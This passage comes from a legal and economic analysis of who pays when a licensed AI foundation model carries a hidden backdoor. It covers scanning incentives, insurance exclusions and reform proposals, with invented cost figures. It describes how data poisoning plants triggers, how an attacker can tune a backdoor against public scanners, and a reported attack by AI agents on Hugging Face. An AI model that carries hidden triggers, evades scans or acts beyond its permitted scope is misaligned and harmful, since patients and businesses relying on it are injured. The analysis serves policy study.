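These calculations rest on several assumptions. The percentages and the cost of the test are invented. Every backdoor causes the full loss unless someone finds it, and all 50 customers suffer the same loss. A company that finds a backdoor avoids the loss at no further cost, and a company that is liable always pays. The €10,000 includes the cost of investigating false alarms. The company is indifferent between a certain loss of €10,000 and a 1% chance of losing €1 million, which is more realistic for a large developer than for a small deployer.

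### Rare backdoors and thorough searches

The chance of a backdoor, p, is the least certain of these figures, because nobody knows how many commercial models contain one. If p is 0.1% instead of 1% and there is one deployer, the test is worth only €1,800 to all parties combined, so there is no reason to encourage it through the law. With 50 deployers, it is worth €90,000 in total and €30,000 to the developer, so the developer still runs it.

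Because the developer bears only a third of the loss from a backdoor, it stops testing when fewer than about one model in 3,000 has one. Counting everyone's losses, testing is worth its cost until the rate falls to about one in 9,000. Between those two rates, the developer skips a test that would be worthwhile overall.

The developer's limited share has a larger effect on how thoroughly it searches. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a backdoor and 50 customers, suppose an expert investigation costing €200,000 would raise the chance of finding the backdoor from 60% to 80%. The improvement would be worth €300,000 to everyone combined but only €100,000 to the developer, so the developer would run just the €10,000 scan. Under a negligence rule that required only the scan, the extra investigation would be worth nothing to the developer, because the scan alone would protect it from liability.

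Testing by one company also reduces the value of testing to the other. Once the developer has scanned the model and found nothing, the chance of a backdoor is about 0.4%. A different test that would find 60% of the remaining backdoors is then worth about €4,800 to the deployer, less than half its cost. Skipping that test is sensible if the developer really did scan the model. But if the deployer only assumes it did, and the developer assumes that its customers run their own tests, neither company tests the model.

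The same condition applies to other precautions. Suppose checking every action the assistant takes would cost the deployer €15,000 and prevent 80% of the loss. The check would be worth €16,000 to the deployer, even with hosted access, and would also catch the model's ordinary mistakes. Liability can therefore give a deployer good reason to add such checks even when it gives no reason to look for backdoors.

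### When knowledge increases liability

Some rules make a company worse off for having looked for backdoors. In the United States, a developer's disclaimer and liability cap may stop protecting it if it knows about a backdoor and doesn't disclose it. A warranty limited to what the supplier knows has a similar effect, because a developer that never scans its model is less likely to know of a backdoor and so less likely to breach the warranty.

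Liability can discourage a developer from looking for backdoors when the results may be ambiguous. If the developer investigates an alarm, wrongly dismisses it and keeps licensing the model, the deployer's lawyers will present the alarm as proof of knowledge or gross negligence. This risk does not discourage a developer that is certain to recognise a backdoor and act on the discovery.

Suppose the scan finds 60% of backdoors, misses 20%, and produces an alarm that the developer wrongly dismisses for the other 20%. Suppose also that a court always lifts the cap and the exclusions when the developer has wrongly dismissed an alarm, which raises its liability from €1 million to €3 million per customer. With 50 customers, this extra liability has an expected cost of 1% × 20% × €100 million, or €200,000. That reduces the scan's value to the developer from €300,000 to €100,000. The developer still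 runs it, but would have less reason to pay for a more expensive one. An honest mistake about an alarm is not fraud, so courts would not always lift the cap, and the real effect is probably smaller.

Acting on a discovery can also be expensive. The 50 customers pay €20 million a year in fees. If the developer had to withdraw the model for a year and refund those fees, finding the backdoor would save it €30 million instead of €50 million, and the scan would be worth €180,000. If the only safe remedy cost more than €50 million, the developer would be financially better off not knowing. Training a leading model from scratch can cost several times that. A developer might avoid retraining by returning to an earlier version, but that does not help if both versions were trained on the same poisoned documents.

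Laws that apply regardless of what the company actually knew, such as the French guarantee against hidden defects and the EU Product Liability Directive, avoid much of this problem. However, the Directive's development risk defence creates a smaller disincentive, because a developer that publishes a better detection method adds to the knowledge that courts will judge it by.

Economists have studied whether liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about the risks they create. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, by Bajtelsmit and Thistle, summarises two 1992 articles that assumed no insurance was available: Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* and one by Kaplow and Shavell. Both found that strict liability does. Kaplow and Shavell thought negligence could encourage too much investigation, because a company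 that learns what care is required can escape liability altogether. Shavell, in his own article, concluded that the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule, including whether failing to investigate can itself count as negligence.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle then add insurance to the model. A company does not know whether its activity would cause large or small losses, but it can find out for free. If it stays ignorant, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out, it can choose better precautions, but it may learn that its activity is dangerous and have to pay a high premium. For a company that dislikes risk, the possibility of a high premium can outweigh the benefit of better precautions, so it prefers not to know.

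Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model fits backdoors imperfectly. In their model, the danger remains after the company discovers it, whereas a developer can withdraw a backdoored foundation model. Their result also requires a risk-averse company, which describes a small deployer better than a large developer. Still, it suggests that a deployer with affordable insurance might avoid a scan if it would have to report the result to its insurer.

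### Losses the company never pays

A company cannot lose more than its assets, so it has little reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds them. If the deployer has the weights but is worth only €500,000, the scan is worth €3,000 to it instead of €12,000. A developer with 50 customers and assets of €20 million would value the scan at €120,000 instead of €300,000. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and considers it substantial, because companies often cause harm that far exceeds their assets.

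A backdoor makes the problem worse by harming many customers at once. Cen and colleagues warn that because the AI industry depends on a few suppliers, one company's failure could lead to many others. A start-up that fine-tunes a medical model for hundreds of clinics might be able to pay for one injury but not for all the injuries a backdoor causes.

Shavell suggests, among other responses, making a second party liable if it has some control over the company that cannot pay. Joint and several liability has a similar effect for the patient's claim, because it gives the developer a reason to choose customers that can pay or to require them to buy insurance. The developer has no such reason in the case of the clinic's €900,000, because it usually owes that money only through its capped contract with the deployer.

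Many injured people may never claim, because nobody connects the wrong order with the model. If people trace only one injury in four to the model, the developer would pay an average of €150,000 for each €600,000 injury. This reduces its incentive to prevent the injuries by three quarters.

In theory, courts could correct this by multiplying damages. If victims succeed in one case out of four, an award of four times the loss restores the full incentive, so the patient would receive €2.4 million. But nobody knows what share of backdoor injuries goes unnoticed, and courts normally award only the actual loss unless the defendant's conduct was bad enough for punitive damages. Shavell adds that higher damages can make companies too cautious when courts are likely to misjudge negligence.

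The chance of tracing an injury also depends on the companies. A developer that deletes old model versions and keeps few logs makes it harder to connect an injury with its model. The EU rules reduce this advantage by presuming a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence or keep legally required logs, but they help only after a victim has suspected the model and sued.

### Deliberate planting

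The testing condition does not apply to a developer that planted the backdoor, because it already knows the backdoor is there. Liability can only discourage it from planting the backdoor. Suppose someone pays the developer €500,000 to add a backdoor that will cause €3 million of harm. If there is a 10% chance that anyone traces the harm to the developer, its expected liability is €300,000, so it still expects to profit. Criminal penalties and loss of reputation may deter it even when damages do not.

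In this situation, only a test by someone else can protect customers. A deployer that holds the weights or an independent specialist could run one. With hosted access, customers depend on test results from the company they have most reason to distrust.

If a rogue employee or an outsider planted the backdoor, the developer still has a reason to search. The person responsible has less to fear from a civil claim, because few individuals could pay €3 million and an anonymous attacker may never be identified. Anyone who plants a backdoor in a model's weights can also run the public scanners on it and revise it until the scanners find nothing. If this reduced the chance of detection from 60% to 10%, the scan would be worth €50,000 to a developer with 50 customers, who would continue scanning, but only €2,000 to a deployer with the weights, who would stop.

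### Whether developers pass liability on through fees

The calculations so far treat the licence fee as fixed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents a mathematical model in which fees change with liability. In it, one developer supplies a foundation model to several competing companies. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each customer. The customers then decide how much more to invest, and finally compete for sales.

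In the basic version, only the customers pay for accidents. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because customers will pay more for a safer model. Its investment helps all of them, so its return grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, the developer may invest so much that the customers need not invest anything. The same effect makes one scan worthwhile for a developer with 50 deployers. The developer may still invest less than would be best for the industry, because the negotiated fees give it only part of the benefit.

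Tsoy then makes the developer liable too. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the customers to the developer, investment and profits stay the same. The developer charges a higher fee to cover its new costs, and the customers can afford it because their costs have fallen. In the clinic case, with a 1% chance of a backdoor, moving the deployer's €2 million liability to the developer would add about €20,000 a year to the €400,000 fee without making anyone search harder.

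In Tsoy's model, liability for harm that nobody previously paid for has two opposing effects on investment. It encourages investment by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making the business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if investment can prevent most accidents. Current tests miss some backdoors and repairs are unreliable, so a developer would still bear part of the new cost however much it spent.

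Tsoy's result about fees assumes that customers know how much the developer has invested and can pay for it. That may not hold for hidden backdoors, because a deployer with hosted access cannot tell a carefully scanned model from one that nobody scanned. Shavell makes the same point about products generally. Liability adds nothing when customers know the risks, because they pay less for dangerous products, but it can be useful when they don't. Moving liability to the developer could therefore increase testing for backdoors, even though it would not in Tsoy's model.

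Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors, such as bad advice, that become steadily rarer as companies add safety data. But a single backdoor can survive ordinary safety training and harm every customer at once. Tsoy's model is therefore better evidence about who ends up paying for everyday mistakes than about whether anyone will look for a backdoor.

Licence terms also affect investment. In the economic model, developers invest more when customers pay a fixed subscription than when they pay per token. Total investment is generally lower when companies build on a free open-weight model, because no supplier is paid to improve it for everyone.

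### When weak rules backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies minimum safety standards rather than liability. It models a developer that creates a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it. The specialist can make up for some of the safety work the developer did not do, but at its own expense.

A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no standard at all. The developer normally invests in safety because a safer product earns more revenue for both companies. If the specialist has to meet a minimum anyway, the developer can save money by doing less, and the specialist then does just enough to comply. In an example with one developer and three specialists, the final product became less safe in two of the three fields. Suitable standards for both the developer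 and the specialists avoided this and could leave them all better off, because each side could rely on the other to do its part.

A minimum standard for customers does not backfire in Tsoy's model. It never reduces anyone's investment, though a very strict standard may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining in the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues. The order of events also differs. In the earlier model, the companies agree on how to share revenue before the developer invests, as in a long licence with a fixed price, so the developer's percentage stays the same if it invests less. In Tsoy's, the developer invests first and a less safe foundation model earns a lower fee, which resembles a licence that the deployer signs after seeing the results of a scan.

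Neither model includes a defect that only the developer can find. In both, a customer can improve safety by spending more. That is true of output checks, but spending more hardly helps a customer find backdoors in a hosted model. If a rule required deployers alone to show that they had tested for backdoors, those with hosted access could comply only by sending test prompts. This testing would produce records but find few backdoors, and developers might treat the rule as a reason to do less themselves.

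### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay for losses that would bankrupt a deployer, but US insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 ISO, a Verisk subsidiary that writes standard policy wording used by many insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's products and completed work.

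The definition is broad. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as covering systems trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". A medication-ordering assistant built on a language model almost certainly fits this definition. If the deployer's product policy contained the third exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay the patient's €600,000 claim, whether a backdoor or an ordinary mistake caused the injury.

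The clinic's €900,000 claim might not have been covered anyway, because standard US general liability wording does not treat electronic data as tangible property. The deployer would have to rely on its errors and omissions policy, which covers customers' claims over faulty services. Those policies may also exclude AI. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' liability and fiduciary policies. It applies to using or developing AI, and even to failing to notice AI content from another company. The deployer's own €1.5 million in refunds and lost sales is even harder to insure, because liability policies pay other people's claims, not the policyholder's own losses.

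It is unclear how common these exclusions are. In July 2026, a Verisk executive who had helped write the ISO wording told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers had adopted it. Two months later, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reported that it had spread widely through commercial general liability insurance. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, found that the market was divided and most insurers' policies did not mention AI.

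A policy that does not mention AI may cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when general policies neither included nor excluded hacking. Insurers later excluded hacking from those policies and sold separate cyber insurance. AI may follow the same course, but separate AI policies have been slow to spread. In Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), Erin Kenneally said that most companies had not bought them. Her company sells risk evidence to insurers, so it benefits from concern about gaps in cover.

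The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability insurance through Lloyd's of London in 2025. But policies tied to a model's average performance may not cover harm from a backdoor. An assistant that gets one order in 10,000 wrong is still 99.99% accurate, even if that order injures a patient. A deployer would need a policy that directly covers hidden behaviour.

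### Whether insurers demand testing

Insurance does not have to remove the incentive to test. Shavell shows that if an insurer can observe a company's precautions and adjust the premium, the company takes the same care as it would without insurance. Suppose a developer insures its €1 million liability for one customer. If the chance of a backdoor is 1%, a premium that just covers the expected loss is €10,000. After a clean scan, the chance is about 0.4% and the premium falls to about €4,000. The saving of about €6,000 equals the value of the test to an uninsured developer.

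A fully insured developer saves nothing by testing if the insurer charges €10,000 whether or not it tests. Insurers normally limit this problem by making the customer bear part of the loss. They also raise premiums after a claim, but that gives developers only a weak incentive to look for backdoors, since a model can work normally for years before its first and largest loss.

Munich Re and Armilla both assess an AI system before they insure it, but it is unclear whether they or any other insurer requires a scan for backdoors. An assessment that measures accuracy on typical tasks would not reveal a backdoor, and cyber insurers' security questionnaires cover passwords and backups, not training data. Standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents, according to a figure from Kenneally that Hinton reports.

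An insurer could ask more of a developer than most deployers can. It could insure the developer only if an independent specialist scans the model, and offer deployers lower premiums only if their supplier allows such a scan. Customers with hosted access would then get some benefit from a test they could not run themselves. But the developer would have to need the insurance, and the largest developers may prefer to bear their own losses.

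Insurers also lack the information to set a sensible premium. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so they are of little use for estimating how often backdoors occur. A single backdoor could also produce claims from many policyholders at once. If an insurer covered 50 deployers for the €2 million each would bear, and charged each the expected annual loss of €20,000, it would collect €1 million a year, but one backdoor in the model they shared would cost it €100 million.

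That helps explain why an insurer might exclude AI instead of pricing it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may still cover the risk for an additional premium, partly because broad exclusions make their policies less attractive. A solvent developer that loses cover has more reason to test, because it must pay any claim itself. Losing cover gives a deployer worth €500,000 little extra reason to test, and it leaves less money for the clinic and the patient to claim.

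## Competing proposals for who should pay

Under existing law, the developer of a backdoored model often pays only part of the loss, and the deployer or its customers bear the rest. Some reformers would make developers pay even if they had been careful. Others would rely mainly on negligence or divide the loss according to what each company controlled. Defenders of the present rules think contracts, existing law and safety regulation are enough.

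Few of these people had backdoors in mind. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents figured prominently in a US Senate hearing on 30 September, and similar incidents also revived the debate in Europe. No hidden trigger in a licensed model set off the agents in these incidents, so a law written in response may do little for a patient who receives the wrong drug because of a backdoor.

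### Strict liability for developers

The most detailed proposal is the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, published in July 2026 for US states to adopt. It classifies a "frontier" model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, even if the developer supplies the model as a service. A frontier model is one that can handle at least two kinds of intellectual task and could cause death, serious injury or similarly grave harm without meaningful human control. A general model that can order medication might well qualify.

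The Institute mainly argues that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the training data, design choices and test results that determine whether a model is safe, and then use contracts to shift liability to deployers that can do little to test it. The argument fits a backdoor in a hosted model very well.

The bill is less strict than a rule that developers pay for all harm. Courts would still apply the state's existing tests for manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings, so a patient injured by a model's unintended behaviour might still have to show that a better design was available. But a developer could not use the model's unexpected behaviour as a defence, and following the state of the art would not always be a sufficient one. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

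The bill cancels any promise to indemnify the developer for these claims, including the customer indemnities in OpenAI's terms and Meta's Llama licence. Its effect on liability caps is less certain because it strikes out terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law for claims". A deployer would argue that "limit" covers caps, while a developer would argue that the whole phrase concerns only where people sue and under which law. The bill also does not define "harm", so it is unclear whether the deployer's refunds count.

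Developers that release weights face the greatest risk of liability. They can avoid it by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. However, an alteration does not count as substantial if the developer should have known that the release would enable it. Developers know that strangers can retrain published weights, so a patient could argue that the developer must pay even for a stranger's backdoor. The developer would answer that it could foresee alterations in general but not this one. If the court agreed, the stranger would be the manufacturer, and the patient would be unlikely to recover €600,000 from an anonymous volunteer.

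The main objection to strict liability concerns insurance. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article summarised on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, argues that wider liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance. It criticises the usual case for strict liability, in which businesses take proper care and their insurance compensates the victims, for ignoring the size of this increase. Backdoors make the problem worse because one defect can produce claims from every customer at once.

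A supporter of strict liability can reply that compensation is only half of its purpose. Only the developer can search a hosted model thoroughly, and the largest developers can pay many injury claims without insurance. This reply is good for hosted models but much weaker when a stranger has altered released weights, because making the developer pay would not help it find a backdoor in a copy it has never seen.

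### Negligence as the main rule

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule, though not as a complete solution, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A developer does not collect all the value its model creates, for example when a free version helps someone recognise a serious illness. If the developer had to pay for all the harm the model caused, it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. Under negligence, it pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

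Ramakrishnan also considers negligence flexible enough for models that do many different things, whereas product liability fits some activities poorly, including open-source release and a developer's own internal use. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University identifies a related difficulty in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). Unlike traditional products, which are simply in a certain condition, AI products behave, and the law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. Backdoors pose less of this difficulty than most AI behaviour because they are fixed features of the weights, and an expert who knows the trigger can usually reproduce them.

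Negligence is hard to prove because a patient who has only a wrong prescription cannot show what the developer did carelessly during training. Ramakrishnan would therefore add a malfunction rule similar to the one in product liability. A case could go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or is clearly less safe than people may legitimately expect. A model that changes a patient's medicine whenever a certain word appears should qualify.

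The rule lets the patient's case reach a jury but does not guarantee a win. A developer that had restricted access to the weights, checked its data and investigated every alarm could still persuade the jury that it had been careful. The patient would then recover nothing from the developer in negligence.

Ramakrishnan's proposal could help some businesses by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. Corrupting a clinic's records resembles sabotage, so the clinic would have a reasonable claim. The deployer would have a weaker claim for the refunds it paid, because it lost that money by withdrawing a product and could have negotiated protection in its licence.

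Ramakrishnan accepts that better tort rules cannot solve everything, because the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan therefore calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers do both. These checks matter a great deal for backdoors because a developer may prefer not to investigate an ambiguous scan result, while an outside specialist with access to the weights could investigate it regardless.

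### Responsibility according to control

Another approach makes each company responsible for what it can control. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less powerful and worse placed to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. A bill announced by Republican senator Josh Hawley in September 2026 would similarly make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

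In a backdoor case, the developer would be responsible for its training data, access to the weights and scanning the model. The deployer would be responsible for letting the assistant order medication without a pharmacist's approval. If the deployer held the weights, it might also have to explain why it had not scanned them.

Dividing liability by control is fair in principle, but companies can shift control to reduce their share. A developer could hand the weights to a deployer that has no specialists to examine them, and a deployer could keep its own share low by refusing the weights. Neither decision makes a backdoor less likely to cause harm. The patient might also have to wait years while the companies argue about percentages.

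The Future of Life Institute's bill includes joint and several liability, which avoids that delay. Courts would then divide the loss between the companies based on factors including each one's contribution to the harm and access to information about the model. Access to information is a better test than possession of the weights, because a deployer that receives the weights still lacks the training records.

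Sharing liability also weakens the developer's incentive to search for a backdoor. If a court assigns the deployer 20% of the loss for omitting a pharmacist's check, that incentive falls by a fifth. Sharing may still be worthwhile if the check would also have caught the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Contract and existing regulation

One argument for leaving the rules alone is that most of the losses fall on businesses, which can decide for themselves who carries a risk. A hospital group with its own specialists may prefer a cheap licence without a warranty, while a start-up may pay more for protection. If the law moved liability to the developer, the licence fee could rise to match, as in Tsoy's economic model. Regulators can still require safeguards before anyone is hurt.

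Existing law can also adapt. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* summarises a paper by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that considers how English law applies to new technology. The Taskforce expects courts to extend existing principles by analogy and thinks AI will be no harder for them than earlier inventions. Freshfields' *New terms of reference for UK product liability reform project* warns that reforms too favourable to claimants would burden businesses and discourage investment.

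Bargaining works badly for hidden backdoors because most customers accept standard terms, and those with hosted access cannot judge the risk. Regulation does not solve the problem either. The AI Act's rule on data poisoning will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and fines under the Act do not compensate anyone. Voluntary promises give victims even less. Roll Call reports that AI executives signed a commitment to safety values at the White House in September 2026 and that President Trump called it "morally binding", but a patient could not sue for breach of it.

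Defenders of the present rules can answer that patients do not depend on contracts, because product liability law already protects them. This is largely true in EU countries that have implemented the revised Directive, but less so in US states whose courts have not decided whether software is a product. Product liability law also does not help the clinic, which is legally a business but is no more able to inspect a foundation model than its patients are.

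### The proposals compared

In the table, the first five rows concern the patient's claim against the original developer.

| | Model bill | Negligence with a malfunction rule | Responsibility according to control | Contract and existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer planted the backdoor | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, and the developer bears nearly all of the loss | Succeeds |
| Rogue employee planted it | Succeeds | Succeeds if the developer was careless about access or supervision | Succeeds, because the developer controlled access | Probably succeeds |
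| Outsider poisoned the training data | Probably succeeds | Succeeds if the developer was careless about its data | Probably succeeds, because the developer chose the data | Probably succeeds |
| Someone altered a copy after release | May succeed if the developer should have known that the release would enable the alteration | Probably fails, unless releasing the weights was itself careless | Probably fails | Probably fails |
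| Training produced it unintentionally | Uncertain, because the usual design-defect tests apply | Depends on what reasonable testing would have revealed | Depends on whose data and decisions caused it | Uncertain |
| Business losses | Unclear, because the bill does not define harm | Possible if the model behaved like a serious wrongdoer | Shared only if the law covers them | Mostly stay with the deployer or its customers |
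| Open-weight models | The developer can remain liable after release | The court asks whether the release was careless | More responsibility moves to whoever holds or alters the weights | Free licences exclude contract claims, and the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software |

The choice of rule makes little difference when the developer planted the backdoor. The proposals differ most over altered copies of the model and over cases where the developer was careful but a backdoor still got in through an employee or the training data.

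### Reform in the European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The proposal would have made fault easier to prove, but it did not include strict liability. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Businesses and individuals could both have relied on it. Its withdrawal therefore matters more to the clinic than to the patient, who gets similar help from the revised Product Liability Directive.

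The European Parliament debated the subject on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Stanciuc notes that parts of the Act are not yet in force.

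The division partly crosses party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), counted Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents, so a new proposal seems unlikely soon.

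Even if the Socialists and Greens prevail, the effect will depend on what the law covers. An act on testing and development would mainly address harm that occurs before a model is released. A clinic that lost its records because of a backdoor in a released model would benefit more from the old proposal's help with evidence.

### Reform in the United Kingdom

The UK is considering changes that would bring its product liability rules closer to the EU's new ones. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page sets out provisional proposals that would treat software and AI systems as products, including those supplied by download or other digital means, and allow compensation for destroyed or corrupted data.

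Other proposals would help a patient who cannot explain how a model failed. When evidence poses exceptional difficulties, courts could presume a defect, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" would apply. According to Freshfields, the terms of reference already recognised that even specialists can find AI hard to understand and that new technologies may contain latent defects.

Developers would keep the existing defences, including the UK's version of the development risk defence, with updates for digital products. The Commission would also extend the final deadline for claims to 25 years for latent harm. As in the EU, the extension would probably not cover a dormant backdoor that causes an immediate injury.

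These rules would probably still not cover business losses. The present Act is designed for consumers. The Commission would add property used both privately and professionally, but a clinic's records are purely professional.

The UK government promised in its October budget to consult in 2027 on where liability for cyber breaches should lie (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The background includes an attack on Jaguar Land Rover that cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The consultation could cover an attacker who uses a backdoor's trigger to break into a company, but an ordinary medication order that activates a backdoor by accident may not count as a breach.

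Pressure for legislation is growing. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. But the Law Commission does not expect to publish its final recommendations until late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

### Reform in the United States

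The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would probably do the most for businesses of the proposals in Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains that the bill classifies AI systems as products and creates a federal right to sue when they cause harm. This would end state-by-state arguments over whether a model is a product.

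The bill's table of contents on congress.wiki lists separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm "to business or consumer", and a section on unconscionable limits on liability. A clinic could therefore expect to have a claim, and a deployer might be able to challenge an extreme cap. The headings do not show whether pure economic loss counts as harm. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

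In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing regulation instead. Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reports that the legislation would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

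A duty to address known risks might not cover a particular hidden backdoor, but it could cover data poisoning, which researchers have already demonstrated. The regulator could then ask for scan results before anyone was injured. An injured patient would still need their own claim. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could block a state from adopting the Future of Life Institute's bill, even if ordinary negligence claims survived.

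Hawley's separate bill on agents, introduced with Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is too narrow for the clinic case because it covers hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October). Its recklessness standard would also be hard to meet, because a developer that does not know about a backdoor has not usually ignored an obvious danger.

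Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a broader bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It might help, for example, a patient who has no contract with the developer.

Courts may get guidance from the American Law Institute before Congress acts. In 2024, the institute announced a project on civil liability for AI. Mark Geistfeld of New York University, one of its two reporters, explained that there were too few court decisions to restate, so the project will set out principles based on the common law. Geistfeld expects hard questions about how to divide responsibility along the supply chain and about the use of open-source code.

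The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it could help the patient, and perhaps the clinic if data count as property, but not the deployer, whose loss is the refunds it paid. As with the Institute's earlier principles on software contracts, nothing in it will become law unless courts adopt it.

The project's direction is still open. Ramakrishnan is the other reporter, which might suggest a preference for negligence. But *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article featured on the project's website, criticises the current Restatement for defining a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended. If courts instead asked what consumers expect, a patient would not have to prove how the developer meant the model to behave. It would then be almost as easy to claim for an unintended backdoor as for a planted one.

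### The clinic case

Suppose an outsider poisoned the training data of a hosted model. The developer has broken a valid warranty, and its licence caps the deployer's contract claims at €400,000. The deployer's contract with the clinic has no cap. The patient and the clinic sue the developer directly under any proposal that allows it.

| Rule | Developer bears | Deployer bears | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
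| Contract and existing product liability law | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000 | €0 |
| Model bill, if harm includes the injury and the records but not the refunds | €1,900,000 | €1,100,000 | €0 |
| Model bill, if harm includes all three losses and the cap is void | €3,000,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Negligence as the only tort claim, both companies careful | €400,000 | €2,000,000 | €600,000 |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's wider duty, developer careless | €1,900,000 | €1,100,000 | €0 |
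| All losses shared by control, with 80% assigned to the developer | €2,400,000 | €600,000 | €0 |

The fourth row is harsher than Ramakrishnan's proposal, which makes negligence the main rule but not the only one.

The kinds of loss a law covers can matter as much as its standard of liability. Under the earlier assumptions about testing, if a developer has 50 customers and bears €1.9 million of loss per customer, the €200,000 expert investigation would be worth €190,000 to it, so it would not pay for one. If it bears €2.4 million per customer, the investigation would be worth €240,000 and the developer would pay for it, even though the deployer shares the loss.
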